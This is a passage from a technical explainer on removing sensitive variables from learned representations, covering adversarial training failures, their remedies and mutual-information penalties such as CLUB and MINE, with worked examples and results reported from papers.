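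Near the origin in the entropy game, w₁ changes at a rate of about −¼w₁w₂² and w₂ at about −¼w₁²w₂. Both weights shrink, but w₁² − w₂² stays constant, so the path also stops on an axis unless the weights start equal in size. From w₁ = 0.008 and w₂ = 0.005, the likelihood path ends at (0.0094, 0) and the entropy path at (0.0062, 0). The entropy game does pull the weights inwards, but the difference between the games is smaller than reported. Neither endpoint leaks the sensitive variable, because everyone has the same X and therefore the same Z. The adversary's form also matters, since Roy and Boddeti found that both games converged when the adversary used z² plus a constant.

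Their other toy example does measure leakage. Points in the plane form four clusters, with shape as Y and colour as S. After training, they froze each encoder and fitted a new logistic regression to predict colour from Z. This classifier was right 70% of the time with the likelihood game's encoder and 63% with the entropy game's. They give no spread over repeated runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. The entropy game also did better on most of their benchmarks.

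### An adversary that is too weak or too strong

Training can fail without cycling if the adversary's strength is wrong. A weak adversary gives the encoder nothing to learn from. For example, when Z is 0 in one group and ±1 in the other, a logistic regression adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone.

A strong adversary causes a different problem. For a two-valued S, let q be the probability the adversary assigns to the true value. In the likelihood game, the signal that passes back to the encoder is proportional to 1 − q. This factor is only 0.01 when the adversary is nearly certain and correct (q = 0.99), but 0.99 when it is nearly certain and wrong (q = 0.01). The encoder therefore gets its weakest signal when Z leaks most, and its strongest once the adversary is already wrong. The entropy objective also gives a weak signal at q = 0.99, with a factor of about 0.05, but its signal falls to zero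 at q = 0.5 and reverses below that, which discourages overshooting.

People who train image generators against an adversary face the same weak signal, and they usually respond by changing the objective. *Stabilizing Adversarial Invariance Induction from Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Iwasawa, Akuzawa and Matsuo, 2020) adapts this change to the removal of S. The encoder learns to raise the probability of a wrong value of S instead of lowering the probability of the true one. For a two-valued S, the factor becomes q, so the signal is strong when the adversary is right. Training with this objective remained unstable in the paper's toy experiments.

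Increasing the weight on the adversarial term has limits too. Iwasawa and colleagues found that a weight of 10 seemed to hide S in images of rotated digits, but the encoder had degenerated and Z no longer predicted the digit better than chance. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, classified the sentiment of tweets, with dialect as S. Bias fell as they raised the weight, but rose again above a weight of about 16.

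### Fooling one adversary but not another

An encoder can completely defeat the training adversary and still leave S easy to predict. Iwasawa and colleagues show this with three clusters of points in the plane, one for each value of S. They trained the adversary alone for 100 updates, then alternated between adversary and encoder. The three values are equally common, so uncertainty about S is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but the training adversary's log-loss often rose above that. Around step 40 it became very large, while the log-loss of a post-hoc adversary with the same architecture stayed level or fell.

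A log-loss above the maximum means that the adversary is confidently wrong, as in the earlier example where the information estimate was negative. Iwasawa and colleagues explain how the encoder causes this. Each update moves a group away from the region where the adversary recognises it, but not necessarily towards the other groups. Suppose one group lies to the left of another. The encoder can move it far to the right, past the other group, so that the current adversary misclassifies it, but a newly trained adversary would separate the two groups as easily as before.

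Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, describe the same failure, in which the encoder evades the adversary instead of removing the information. They also say that the two networks can cycle whatever the adversary's capacity, even if it trains to convergence before each encoder step. They offer no experiment to support this claim, and the two-number game suggests it is too broad. If the payoff is wd − ½w², the best adversary sets w = d, and ordinary gradient descent on the encoder then minimises ½d² without cycling. In the original game, the payoff wd has no best w unless something limits the size of w, so the adversary cannot train to convergence.

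### Variation between random seeds

The same code can also succeed with one set of random starting weights and fail with another. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) measured this on synthetic data for which a perfect encoder exists. Each X is a point in the plane. One group forms clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), all with unit variance. Y is 1 when a point's two coordinates have the same sign.

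The encoder receives both X and S, so it can leave the first group unchanged and reverse the sign of both coordinates in the second. The two groups then have identical distributions. Y is unchanged, and in the new coordinates it is 1 almost exactly when the first coordinate is positive. Dropping the second coordinate would also hide S, but it would make Z useless for predicting Y.

Balunović and colleagues ran adversarial training with 100 random seeds and plotted how often an adversary could recover S from each result. The rate was rarely close to 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. These failures must come from the training, since S can be hidden here with almost no loss of accuracy. The experiment does not show which of the problems above was responsible, but they mention saddle points and the limited class of adversaries. Their own method, which uses invertible encoders whose leakage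 they can certify, hid S reliably on the same data. One successful run of adversarial training is weak evidence that the next will succeed, so anyone releasing representations needs to test each trained encoder.

### More steps for the adversary

The simplest remedy, suggested by Moyer and colleagues, is to update the adversary several times for each encoder update. Iwasawa and colleagues tested one and eight adversary updates on their clusters. Uncertainty about S stayed far below its maximum with one update and came much closer with eight, but training still fluctuated and converged slowly.

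Extra adversary steps help when the adversary lags behind the encoder, but they don't stop the cycling. In the w-times-d game, taking eight adversary steps per encoder step shortens the cycle from about 63 rounds to about 22, but d swings as widely as before.

### Several adversaries

Several adversaries may be harder for an encoder to fool than one, but making them different is difficult. Han and colleagues found that adversaries with different random starting weights tend to learn much the same thing, and therefore added a penalty for every pair whose hidden layers resemble each other. For hidden-layer outputs hᵢ and hⱼ, the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of hᵢᵀhⱼ (the sum of its squared entries), which is zero when the two outputs are orthogonal.

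They tested this on tweets, with sentiment as Y and dialect as S. In the training data, 80% of the tweets were either happy and in African-American English or sad and in Standard American English. The test data were balanced. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten random seeds, in per cent. The true positive gap is the difference between the dialect groups in how often the classifier recognises tweets with the positive label. The last column is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts dialect from Z, where guessing gives 50%.

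| Training | Accuracy for Y | True positive gap | Accuracy for S from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6 ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 0.2 |
| One adversary | 74.3 ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 84.3 ± 1.0 |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 85.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5 ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 84.5 ± 0.5 |

The diverse adversaries reduced the gap and roughly halved its variation between seeds, and using five or eight of them brought little further benefit. This is good evidence that diversity steadies training and makes this classifier's decisions fairer. However, Z leaked about as much sensitive information as it did without any adversary, so the results don't show that diversity removes that information. Han and colleagues attribute the leakage partly to their set-up, in which they trained only two layers on top of a large, fixed pretrained encoder.

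Kehrenberg and colleagues kept their adversaries different from one another by restarting them. They used five adversaries for coloured digits, with colour as S, and ten for photographs of celebrities, with gender as S. After each pass through the data, each adversary had a 20% chance (33% for the photographs) of restarting from random weights. Restarts change an adversary's weaknesses, so the encoder is less likely to succeed by exploiting them. On the Adult dataset, one adversary was enough. They did not measure the effect of the restarts alone. In earlier work summarised by Han and colleagues, restarting a single adversary worked less well than training several together, and even with several, new classifiers could usually still detect S.

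### Giving the encoder a target

Iwasawa and colleagues' own remedy addresses the missing direction in the encoder's updates. The adversary trains as usual, but the encoder no longer tries to make it wrong. Instead, the encoder makes the adversary's output for each person resemble its average output for the other groups. For a person in group j, the loss is

Σ over i ≠ j of KL(q̄ᵢ ‖ q(· | z)),

where q̄ᵢ is the adversary's average output for group i. A running average of q̄ᵢ avoids a pass through all the data at every step. Moving a group past the others no longer pays, because the adversary's output would stop matching theirs.

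On the toy clusters, this method reached the maximum uncertainty about S within a few iterations in every configuration. Another test used data from wearable sensors, with the user's activity as Y and the user's identity as S. Each method was scored by how rarely a post-hoc adversary could identify the user (lower is better), among models that lost at most one or three percentage points of accuracy on the activity. The new method was best in seven of ten comparisons. In one of them, the adversary identified the user 46.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% after ordinary adversarial training and 93.9% with no adversary in training. But on a second dataset, with a three-point allowance, the adversary identified the user only 17.9% of the time after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 49.9% after the new method.

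The method still depends on a competent adversary. Unless the adversary preserves all the differences between the groups' distributions of Z, matching its outputs across groups does not guarantee that those distributions match. For example, if the adversary outputs 0.5 for everyone, the loss is zero no matter how much Z reveals about the sensitive variable.

### Smoothness and better solvers

The w-times-d game cycles because nothing limits w or d. A gradient penalty limits w by penalising the adversary when its output changes steeply with Z. For a linear adversary that slope is w, so the payoff can become wd − ½w². The adversary's update is then w ← w + 0.1(d − w), and the game converges even when both players update at the same time.

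Another approach keeps the payoff unchanged and follows the gradients more accurately. In the extra-gradient method, both players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the trial point, and then use those gradients to step from the original point. Heun's method instead uses the average of the gradients at the two points. Starting from d = 1 and w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the rules compare as follows.

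| Update rule | Distance from the solution after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Heun's method | 1.001 |
| Alternating steps | 0.98, still cycling |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous steps with the penalty ½w² | 0.008 |

*Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) analyses gradient reversal in these terms and proposes higher-order solvers, of which Heun's method is a simple example. Its experiments are on domain adaptation, the task for which Ganin and colleagues introduced gradient reversal. These experiments measure prediction on new data, and good predictions do not show that Z has lost its information about S.

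Iwasawa and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on hiding identity. Adding it to ordinary adversarial training made the user harder to identify in six of their ten comparisons and easier in four. Their own method includes the penalty, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary training plus the penalty. In the example above, the post-hoc adversary identified the user 61.9% of the time with that combination and 46.2% with their method, so most of the improvement came from the new target. When they tested predictions on unseen styles of picture, the penalty accounted for nearly all the gain, with average accuracy of 66.8% for the penalty alone and 66.9% for their method.

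### Entropy-based training with many classes

In *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, Klein and Nabi (2025) adapt the entropy game to sensitive variables with many values. They attribute poor results in earlier work to predictors and adversaries learning at different speeds, and they train the encoder for a while before adding the adversarial term. For each example, their method, which they call focal entropy, picks out a few values of S that are hard to tell apart. The encoder makes the adversary's probabilities equal within that set and, separately, among the remaining values.

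One test uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. S is the class, such as tulips, and Y is a broader category of five classes, such as flowers. Replacing plain entropy with focal entropy raised accuracy for Y from 70% to 82%, while a post-hoc adversary identified the class 16% of the time either way. With Y predicted that accurately, 16% is almost unavoidable, because an adversary that names the right category 82% of the time and then picks one of its five classes at random will be right 16.4% of the time. On photographs of celebrities, with identity as S, the same change cut the post-hoc adversary's accuracy from 6.1% to below 1% and left accuracy for Y at 90%. A post-hoc adversary with about twice the capacity of the training adversary did only slightly better than a normal one, at 0.9% compared with 0.7%.

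These experiments on removing a sensitive variable suggest that the choice of entropy objective affects leakage. They are not direct evidence about stability, because the comparisons give single results without the spread over random seeds.

### A feedback controller

Control theory offers a more general approach. *Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) treats the two players' weights as a moving physical system and adds a controller that slows it down. Each player's update uses its own gradient, scaled down by a factor of 1 − λ, plus β times the other player's gradient.

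Luo and colleagues prove that with enough damping, the speed of the weights falls exponentially near a solution. The theorem limits the weights' speed, not their distance from the solution, and a heavily damped system can stop somewhere other than a solution. The theorem also assumes continuous time, and they leave the stability of discrete steps to future work.

The controller can help or hurt, depending on the sign of β. In the w-times-d game with λ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 4.0 if β is 0.1, which is worse than with no controller, and 0.55 if β is −0.1. If the payoff were −w × d, the positive value would help instead. The algorithm pairs the two networks' weights in order, the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. In large networks there is no obvious reason for all these pairs to need the same sign.

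Luo and colleagues report that their controller stopped the cycling in a two-number game much like this one and improved image generation on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the standard measure of distance between generated and real images fell from 3.37 to 2.91, and its fluctuation over the last day of training fell from 0.24 to 0.02. They did not test the controller on removing a sensitive variable, and the improvement may not carry over to that task. A generator has a fixed target, the distribution of real images, whereas an encoder changes both groups' distributions at once and must also preserve Y.

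## How do direct penalties on mutual information work?

Much of the instability described above comes from training two networks with opposing objectives. Direct penalties replace the mutual information I(Z;S) with a quantity that every network in the model can be trained to reduce. Ideally this quantity is an upper bound, so that a poor helper network overestimates the leakage instead of underestimating it, as a poor adversary does. Moyer and colleagues derived such a bound, and several later methods keep its structure but change one of its terms.

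### Deriving the bound

The encoder in this method is random. Given an input x, it draws Z from a distribution q(z | x), and it receives only X, not S. Write I(Z;X | S) for the information that Z gives about X to someone who already knows S. The chain rule for mutual information splits what Z reveals about X and S together in two ways:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;S | X) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;X | S).

The encoder computes Z from X and independent noise, so someone who knows X learns nothing further about S from Z. The term I(Z;S | X) is therefore zero, and

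I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X | S).

The leakage is everything that Z reveals about the input, minus the part that would still be news to someone who knew S. Writing that part as a difference of entropies gives

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X | S) + H(X | Z, S).

The encoder has no influence on H(X | S), which is a property of the data. The last term, the uncertainty about X that remains given both Z and S, depends on probabilities that nobody knows. A conditional decoder supplies estimates of them, p(x | z, s). As with the adversary, its average log-loss is never less than the true entropy, so

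I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X | S) − E[log p(X | Z, S)].

The unknown entropy has a plus sign here instead of the minus sign it has in the adversary's lower bound, so this bound is an upper bound. It exceeds the true mutual information by the decoder's average KL error.

### Why the penalty removes S

Suppose X consists of two independent fair coin flips, S and U, so H(X | S) is one bit. The table compares four encoders, each with an ideal decoder that receives both Z and S. All values are in bits.

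| Z contains | I(Z;X) | Reconstruction loss | Bound | True I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and U | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding S to Z raises I(Z;X) by one bit but does not improve the reconstruction, because the decoder already has S. Adding U also raises I(Z;X) by one bit, but it lowers the reconstruction loss by the same amount. The penalty therefore increases when the encoder adds S but stays the same when it adds U, so whether the encoder should keep U depends on the rest of the loss.

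This neutrality depends on a good decoder. Suppose that when Z contains only U, the decoder gives the correct X a probability of 0.8 instead of 1. The reconstruction loss and the bound are then both 0.32 bits, although the true leakage is zero. An encoder that outputs nothing still scores zero, so the penalty now favours deleting U, even though U is unrelated to S. Minimising a loose upper bound still limits leakage about S, but it also removes useful information.

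### The loss and its cost

When there is no particular task, Moyer and colleagues add the penalty to a variational autoencoder. The networks minimise the average of

KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z)) + λ KL(q(Z | X) ‖ q(Z)) − (1 + λ) log p(X | Z, S).

Here p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal, and q(z) is the actual distribution of Z over all inputs. The second term is the penalty's I(Z;X), since mutual information is the average divergence between the codes for one input and the codes for everyone. With a task label Y, the loss becomes

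−log p(Y | Z) + (β + λ) KL(q(Z | X) ‖ q(Z)) − λ log p(X | Z, S),

where β is an optional extra weight on compression. The encoder, decoder and predictor all lower the same loss, so this method has no adversary in any sense.

The difficult part is q(z). If each input produces a Gaussian distribution of codes, q(z) is a mixture of as many Gaussians as there are inputs, and no simple formula gives the divergence from it. Moyer and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to replace it with an average over pairs:

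KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z)) ≤ average over x′ of KL(q(z | x) ‖ q(z | x′)).

Each term on the right compares two Gaussians and has an exact formula. If both have variance σ² and their means are μ and μ′, it is (μ − μ′)²/2σ² per coordinate. The model computes this for every pair in a batch, so the cost grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 128, the size they used, gives 16,384 pairs, and a batch of 256 gives 65,536. Matrix operations keep this fast in practice. (Their formula has sums where the bound requires averages, which would make the term grow with the batch.)

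The pairwise average can be very loose. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely, with codes centred at −3 and +3 and a variance of 1. Z can carry at most one bit about which input produced it, but the average over pairs is 9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 13 bits. The average keeps growing as the codes move apart, even after the information has reached its maximum. In effect, it penalises the spread of the codes relative to the noise.

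### Why the encoder must be noisy

If the encoder were a deterministic continuous function that gave every input its own code, Z would identify a continuous X to unlimited precision, and I(Z;X) would be infinite. In a finite dataset, I(Z;X) would be finite but constant. For example, if the 45,222 people in the Adult dataset all have distinct records and distinct codes, I(Z;X) is log₂ 45,222, or about 15.5 bits, whatever the encoder's weights, so penalizing it provides no gradient for training the encoder.

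Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2023), describe this problem and state that I(Z;S) is infinite too. But I(Z;S) cannot exceed one bit when S has only two values. The finite-data version of the problem does apply to I(Z;S). If every record has its own code, a lookup table can recover S perfectly from the codes, so I(Z;S) computed on the dataset equals H(S) whatever the network's weights are.

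Adding Gaussian noise to the codes makes the mutual information between X and Z finite and sensitive to the encoder's weights. If the means of the codes follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, a one-dimensional Z carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits about X. This is half a bit when σ is 1 and 3.3 bits when σ is 0.1.

The bound applies only to the noisy code, so it doesn't protect a data owner who releases the mean of q(z | x) instead. Suppose the mean is 0.01 for everyone in one group and −0.01 for everyone in the other, and σ is 1. A noisy draw of Z then reveals less than a thousandth of a bit about S, but the mean reveals S with certainty.

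### Replacing the distribution of codes with a fixed one

Replacing q(z) with a fixed distribution r(z), such as a standard normal, avoids comparing all pairs and requires only one divergence per input. The average of KL(q(Z | X) ‖ r(Z)) is still an upper bound on I(Z;X), because it equals I(Z;X) + KL(q(Z) ‖ r(Z)). The second term is the gap between the bound and the mutual information, and the encoder can reduce it only by making the overall distribution of codes resemble r.

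*Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to predict how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. X is the patient's medical profile, S is the treatment and Y is the outcome. Doctors tend to give a drug to sicker patients, so a model has few healthier treated patients to learn from. If Z is independent of S, treated and untreated patients have the same distribution of Z, and what the model learns from one group is more likely to hold for the other.

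Tang and colleagues make this precise with a bound. The expected error on unobserved outcomes exceeds the error on observed ones by at most √2 κ √I(Z;S), where κ limits the size of the loss and the information is in nats. In the running example, where I(Z;S) is 0.119 bits, the excess could be as large as 0.41κ. Their networks minimise the average of

L(Y, g(Z, S)) + λ KL(q(Z | X) ‖ r(Z)) − λ log p(X | Z, S).

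The predictor g receives the treatment as well as Z, so changing S while holding Z fixed gives a prediction for another treatment.

The theory also assumes that Z retains everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as the severity of an illness often does. An encoder that makes Z independent of the treatment by discarding severity would satisfy the penalty but violate this assumption, so independence is a riskier goal here than it is for fairness.

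On simulated data with 2 to 18 treatment components, their method was best in 13 of 21 comparisons (three error measures at each of seven sizes). The other methods included gradient reversal and a penalty on HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence. With 1,000 components, its error in estimating individual treatment effects was only slightly lower, at 8.34 compared with 8.52 for the HSIC penalty and 8.65 for gradient reversal. TARNet, a network with no penalty on dependence, had the lowest error on individual effects at three of the seven smaller sizes, so removing S may explain only part of the gains.

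In their test of different penalty weights, a strong penalty made predictions less accurate. With two treatment components, raising λ from 0.0001 to 10 increased the error in predicting outcomes from 0.54 to 1.42. HSIC between Z and S fell by about three quarters between the weakest and strongest penalties they tried. Accuracy was generally best with λ at 0.01 or below, where the penalty removes much less of the dependence.

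### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A weight such as λ has no direct interpretation, so users must try many values to reach a given level of leakage. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Song and colleagues instead let the user set a limit ε on leakage. They train an encoder that receives both X and S to maximise the useful information, I(Z;X | S), while keeping I(Z;S) below ε. A conditional decoder is again used to estimate the useful information.

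Their first way of enforcing the limit is to cap the average divergence between the encoder's codes and a fixed distribution. This divergence is an upper bound on I(Z;S), but also on the sum I(Z;S) + I(Z;X | S). In one experiment on Adult, they capped it at 10, and the trained encoder had an estimated I(Z;X | S) of 9.94 and an I(Z;S) of 0.08. Gender holds at most one bit, so a cap of 10 does not limit leakage. Lowering the cap to 0.1 would limit it, but would also leave Z with almost no useful information.

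They therefore add a second, tighter constraint that caps an adversary's estimate of I(Z;S) at ε. The true leakage can exceed ε by the adversary's average KL error, which is unknown during training.

The method enforces both limits with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that rise while a limit is exceeded and fall otherwise. One training run replaced a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights and produced more informative representations. The results did not depend much on how long the adversary trained between encoder updates. With 1 to 10 adversary steps per encoder step, the estimated leakage on Adult ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, within the limit of 0.10. These are kernel density estimates for a ten-dimensional Z, so they have errors of their own.

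### A contrastive estimate in place of the decoder

The decoder in Moyer and colleagues' bound must model the full distribution of X, which is difficult for images and other complex data. Simple decoders assume that the features are independent given Z and S, and a poor fit loosens the bound. Gupta and colleagues' *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* estimates I(Z;X | S) without reconstructing X.

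Their method trains a scoring function f(z, x, s) to match people with their codes. For each person, it compares the person's own code with codes z₁, …, z_M from people with the same value of S:

I(Z;X | S) ≥ E[ log ( e^{f(Z, X, S)} / ((1/M) Σⱼ e^{f(zⱼ, X, S)}) ) ].

All the codes come from one group, so information about S does not help identify the right one. The encoder and the scoring function are both trained to increase this estimate, so training is not adversarial. The method combines the estimate with the fixed-prior bound on I(Z;X) to penalise leakage.

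The contrastive estimate is capped at log M, because the fraction inside the logarithm cannot exceed M when the correct code is one of the M codes. With 256 codes, the estimate is at most 8 bits. If I(Z;X | S) is larger than that, the method underestimates it and therefore overstates the leakage.

The method also changes the task term, rewarding the encoder for I(Y;Z | S) instead of I(Y;Z). This removes the conflict that arises when Y and S are related. In practice, the predictor is given S during training. However, Z may then become useful only in combination with S. If Y is the exclusive-or of S and another bit, a Z containing that bit predicts Y perfectly with S but not at all without it.

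In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues had to weight the two information terms separately and settled on I(Z;X) − 2 I(Z;X | S), which is no longer an upper bound on leakage. In the coin example, a Z that contains both S and U leaks one bit but scores 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, the same as a Z that contains nothing. A Z that contains only U scores −1, so minimising the penalty still favours this Z, which is the right answer. But a low score does not mean that leakage is low, and the paper's guarantee on downstream parity requires a separate, valid bound.

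### MINE leads back to a minimax problem

Other methods estimate I(Z;S) directly. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, train a network T(z, s) to give high scores to real pairs of Z and S and low scores to shuffled pairs, in which S comes from a different person. Their estimator, MINE, uses the inequality

I(Z;S) ≥ E over real pairs of [T] − log E over shuffled pairs of [e^T],

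and trains T to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

To minimise I(Z;S), the encoder must minimise the same estimate that MINE's network T maximises, so training is a minimax problem, as in earlier adversarial methods. If an adversary outputs q(s | z), we can set T equal to log q(s | z) − log p(s). The average of e^T over shuffled pairs is then exactly 1, so its logarithm is 0, and MINE's estimate becomes H(S) − CE(q), which is the adversary's own lower bound. When S takes only a few values, minimising MINE's estimate is therefore adversarial training with a differently structured network. MINE's practical advantage is that T can also score pairs in which S is continuous, such as age.

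According to *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022), MINE is unlikely to overestimate the information when the sample size is large. Like an adversary, it is therefore more likely to underestimate leakage than to overestimate it. A larger network can detect more leakage but needs more data to train. Belghazi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value with a suitable network and enough data, and *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) adds error bounds for networks of finite size.

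### CLUB and its auxiliary network

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, set out to provide an upper bound that needs only samples. Applied to a sensitive variable, their Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound is

E over real pairs of [log p(S | Z)] − E over shuffled pairs of [log p(S | Z)].

With the true probabilities, this quantity is at least I(Z;S). The difference is the average over s of [log p(s) − E[log p(s | Z)]], which is zero or positive by Jensen's inequality because p(s) is the average of p(s | Z).

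The true p(s | z) is unknown, so an auxiliary network q(s | z) estimates it. Like a training adversary, this network is a classifier that predicts S from Z. With q in place of p, the formula is not always an upper bound. In the running example, Z agrees with S 70% of the time, and the true mutual information is 0.119 bits. The table gives both estimates, in bits, for classifiers with different levels of confidence that S equals Z.

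| Classifier's probability | Adversary's estimate | CLUB estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| 0.6 | 0.088 | 0.117 |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| 0.9 | −0.103 | 0.634 |

CLUB's estimate is about twice the true mutual information when the classifier is correct, and it falls below the true value when the classifier's predictions are underconfident. Cheng and colleagues prove that CLUB remains an upper bound if the classifier's joint distribution with Z is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the distribution of real pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. If this condition fails, the estimate is still within ε of the true value, where ε is a bound on the classifier's KL error. Both results are useful once the classifier fits well, but every training step changes the encoder and makes the previous fit out of date.

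Their algorithm therefore alternates between a classifier step that improves the classifier's log-loss and an encoder step that lowers the CLUB estimate. The two networks optimize different objectives, so this is not strictly a minimax problem, but it still has one of the failures described earlier. If the encoder reverses Z before the classifier adapts, so that Z now disagrees with S 70% of the time, the CLUB estimate drops from 0.244 to −0.244 bits even though the true leakage has not changed.

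CLUB does fix another problem with the likelihood game, where the encoder's training signal nearly vanishes when the adversary is confident and correct. With two groups of equal size, CLUB's loss for the encoder is half the log-odds that the classifier gives to a person's true group, so the signal has the same strength however confident the classifier is.

Cheng and colleagues tested CLUB on domain adaptation. On the task of adapting from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, their faster version, which compares each real pair with one shuffled pair, reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for MINE in the same model. Two other upper bounds reached only about 76%, less than all three lower bounds in the comparison, so a penalty does not work well just because it is an upper bound. Like the other domain adaptation results, these figures do not measure leakage.

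CLUB needs no auxiliary network to estimate I(Z;X), because the encoder's distribution q(z | x) is known. The formula then reduces to the average over pairs in Moyer and colleagues' method. Whether CLUB involves an adversary therefore depends on which mutual information it estimates.

### A glaucoma model that tried both

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) trains a model to detect glaucoma from retinal images and clinical notes. It treats race, gender, ethnicity and language as sensitive variables, and combines adversaries with a mutual information penalty. In one experiment, it uses CLUB for the penalty and reuses the adversaries as CLUB's auxiliary networks, which is possible because both predict S from Z.

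Their final model uses a different penalty. The model learns 64 reference vectors and describes each image by 64 weights, which are larger for nearer vectors. The average weights within each group form a probability distribution, and a formula uses these distributions to calculate the mutual information between the choice of vector and S. The parity gap, averaged over the four variables, was 5.1 percentage points with this penalty and 8.2 with CLUB. The standard deviations over three seeds were 1.2 and 4.0, so the advantage is uncertain.

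The penalty needs no auxiliary classifier, but it compares only average weights, so it can reach zero while Z still reveals S, as Zemel and colleagues' penalty can. It must also estimate these averages from batches of 32 images, which contain few patients from the smaller groups. The direct penalty did not make the adversaries redundant either. Without them, the average gap rose from 5.1 to 6.4 points, although that difference is also within the variation between seeds.

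### Networks whose information can be computed

Cerrato and colleagues avoid estimation by changing the network. In one layer, each neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that depends on the input. Averaging these probabilities over everyone, and then within each group, gives H(Zᵢ) and H(Zᵢ | S) for neuron i, and the difference is I(Zᵢ;S). A neuron that outputs 1 with average probability 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other carries 0.119 bits, as in the running example. The loss is

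γ Σᵢ I(Zᵢ;S) + (1 − γ) × task loss.

No other network takes part in computing the penalty, and only one layer needs random neurons.

The sum over neurons can be smaller than the information in the whole layer, although Cerrato and colleagues also state that it is an upper bound. For example, one neuron could copy a random bit that is unrelated to S, and a second could output the exclusive-or of that bit and S. Each neuron outputs 1 half the time in both groups, so the sum is zero, yet the two neurons together determine S exactly. The paper's proof assumes that neurons are at least as strongly related in the whole population as they are within groups, but these two are unrelated in the population and perfectly related within each group.

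When the sum is zero, every neuron has the same average in both groups, which is the linear guardedness defined at the start. In the experiments, classifiers trained to predict S from Z did little better than guessing on new data, so combinations of neurons don't seem to have revealed S either. A second version of the method estimates the information in the whole layer by counting patterns of neurons. This accounts for combinations, but the number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron, so a layer of 30 has over a billion.

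### What a sample can establish

All of these methods except the per-neuron penalty must estimate information about high-dimensional variables from a limited sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on such estimates that holds for any method. Suppose a procedure takes N samples, where N is at least 50, and reports a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. Then, for any distribution, the reported value will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%.

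Samples rarely contain rare events, so for any distribution with very high entropy, another with an entropy of only about 2 ln N nearly always produces the same kind of sample, where N is the number of data points. A lower bound on entropy that is reliable for both distributions therefore cannot exceed the smaller value. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof of how many samples MINE needs. That number can grow exponentially with the largest score the network T is allowed to output.

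When S has two values, I(Z;S) is at most 0.69 nats, well under the limit of 14.7 even for a batch of 128, so the limit does not prevent measuring it. The difficulty is with the larger terms, I(Z;X) and I(Z;X | S), which the bounds of Moyer and colleagues and their successors subtract from each other. In Song and colleagues' experiment on Adult, the useful information was 9.94 and the leakage was 0.08, so a 1% error in the first is larger than the second.

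Training can ignore the constant H(X | S), because it does not depend on the encoder, but stating the bound in bits requires a lower bound on this constant. McAllester and Stratos prove that lower bounds on entropy face the same logarithmic limit. Images may have an entropy of hundreds of bits or more, so no sample of realistic size can establish a lower bound close to the true value without assumptions about the data. Minimizing the bound can therefore reduce leakage, but it does not certify how much remains.

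McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies, each approximated by a model's log-loss. In general, this estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. When S has only two values, however, H(S) is easy to estimate accurately, and the difference becomes H(S) − CE(q), which is the same as the adversary's estimate.

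## Can the adversary's problem be solved exactly?

In some games the adversary needs no training, because a formula gives its best response. Take the two-number game again, in which d is the difference between the groups' average values of Z and w is the weight of a linear adversary. Training circled the solution because both players moved in small steps and nothing limited w. Suppose instead that w must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice is then 1 when d is positive and −1 when it is negative, for a score of |d|, and the encoder can simply minimise d². (Minimising |d| works less well, because its slope never gets smaller and fixed steps end up hopping back and forth across zero.) With a step size of 0.1, the update is

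d ← d − 0.1 × 2d = 0.8d,

so d shrinks by a fifth at each step and is about 1% of its starting value after 20 steps.

When the adversary's problem can be solved exactly, the overall problem is still minimax, but there is no need to train an adversary. However, the adversary has to be restricted. A linear adversary detects only differences in averages. A formula for a stronger adversary requires a class of functions rich enough to detect other differences but simple enough to search exactly.

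### Maximum mean discrepancy

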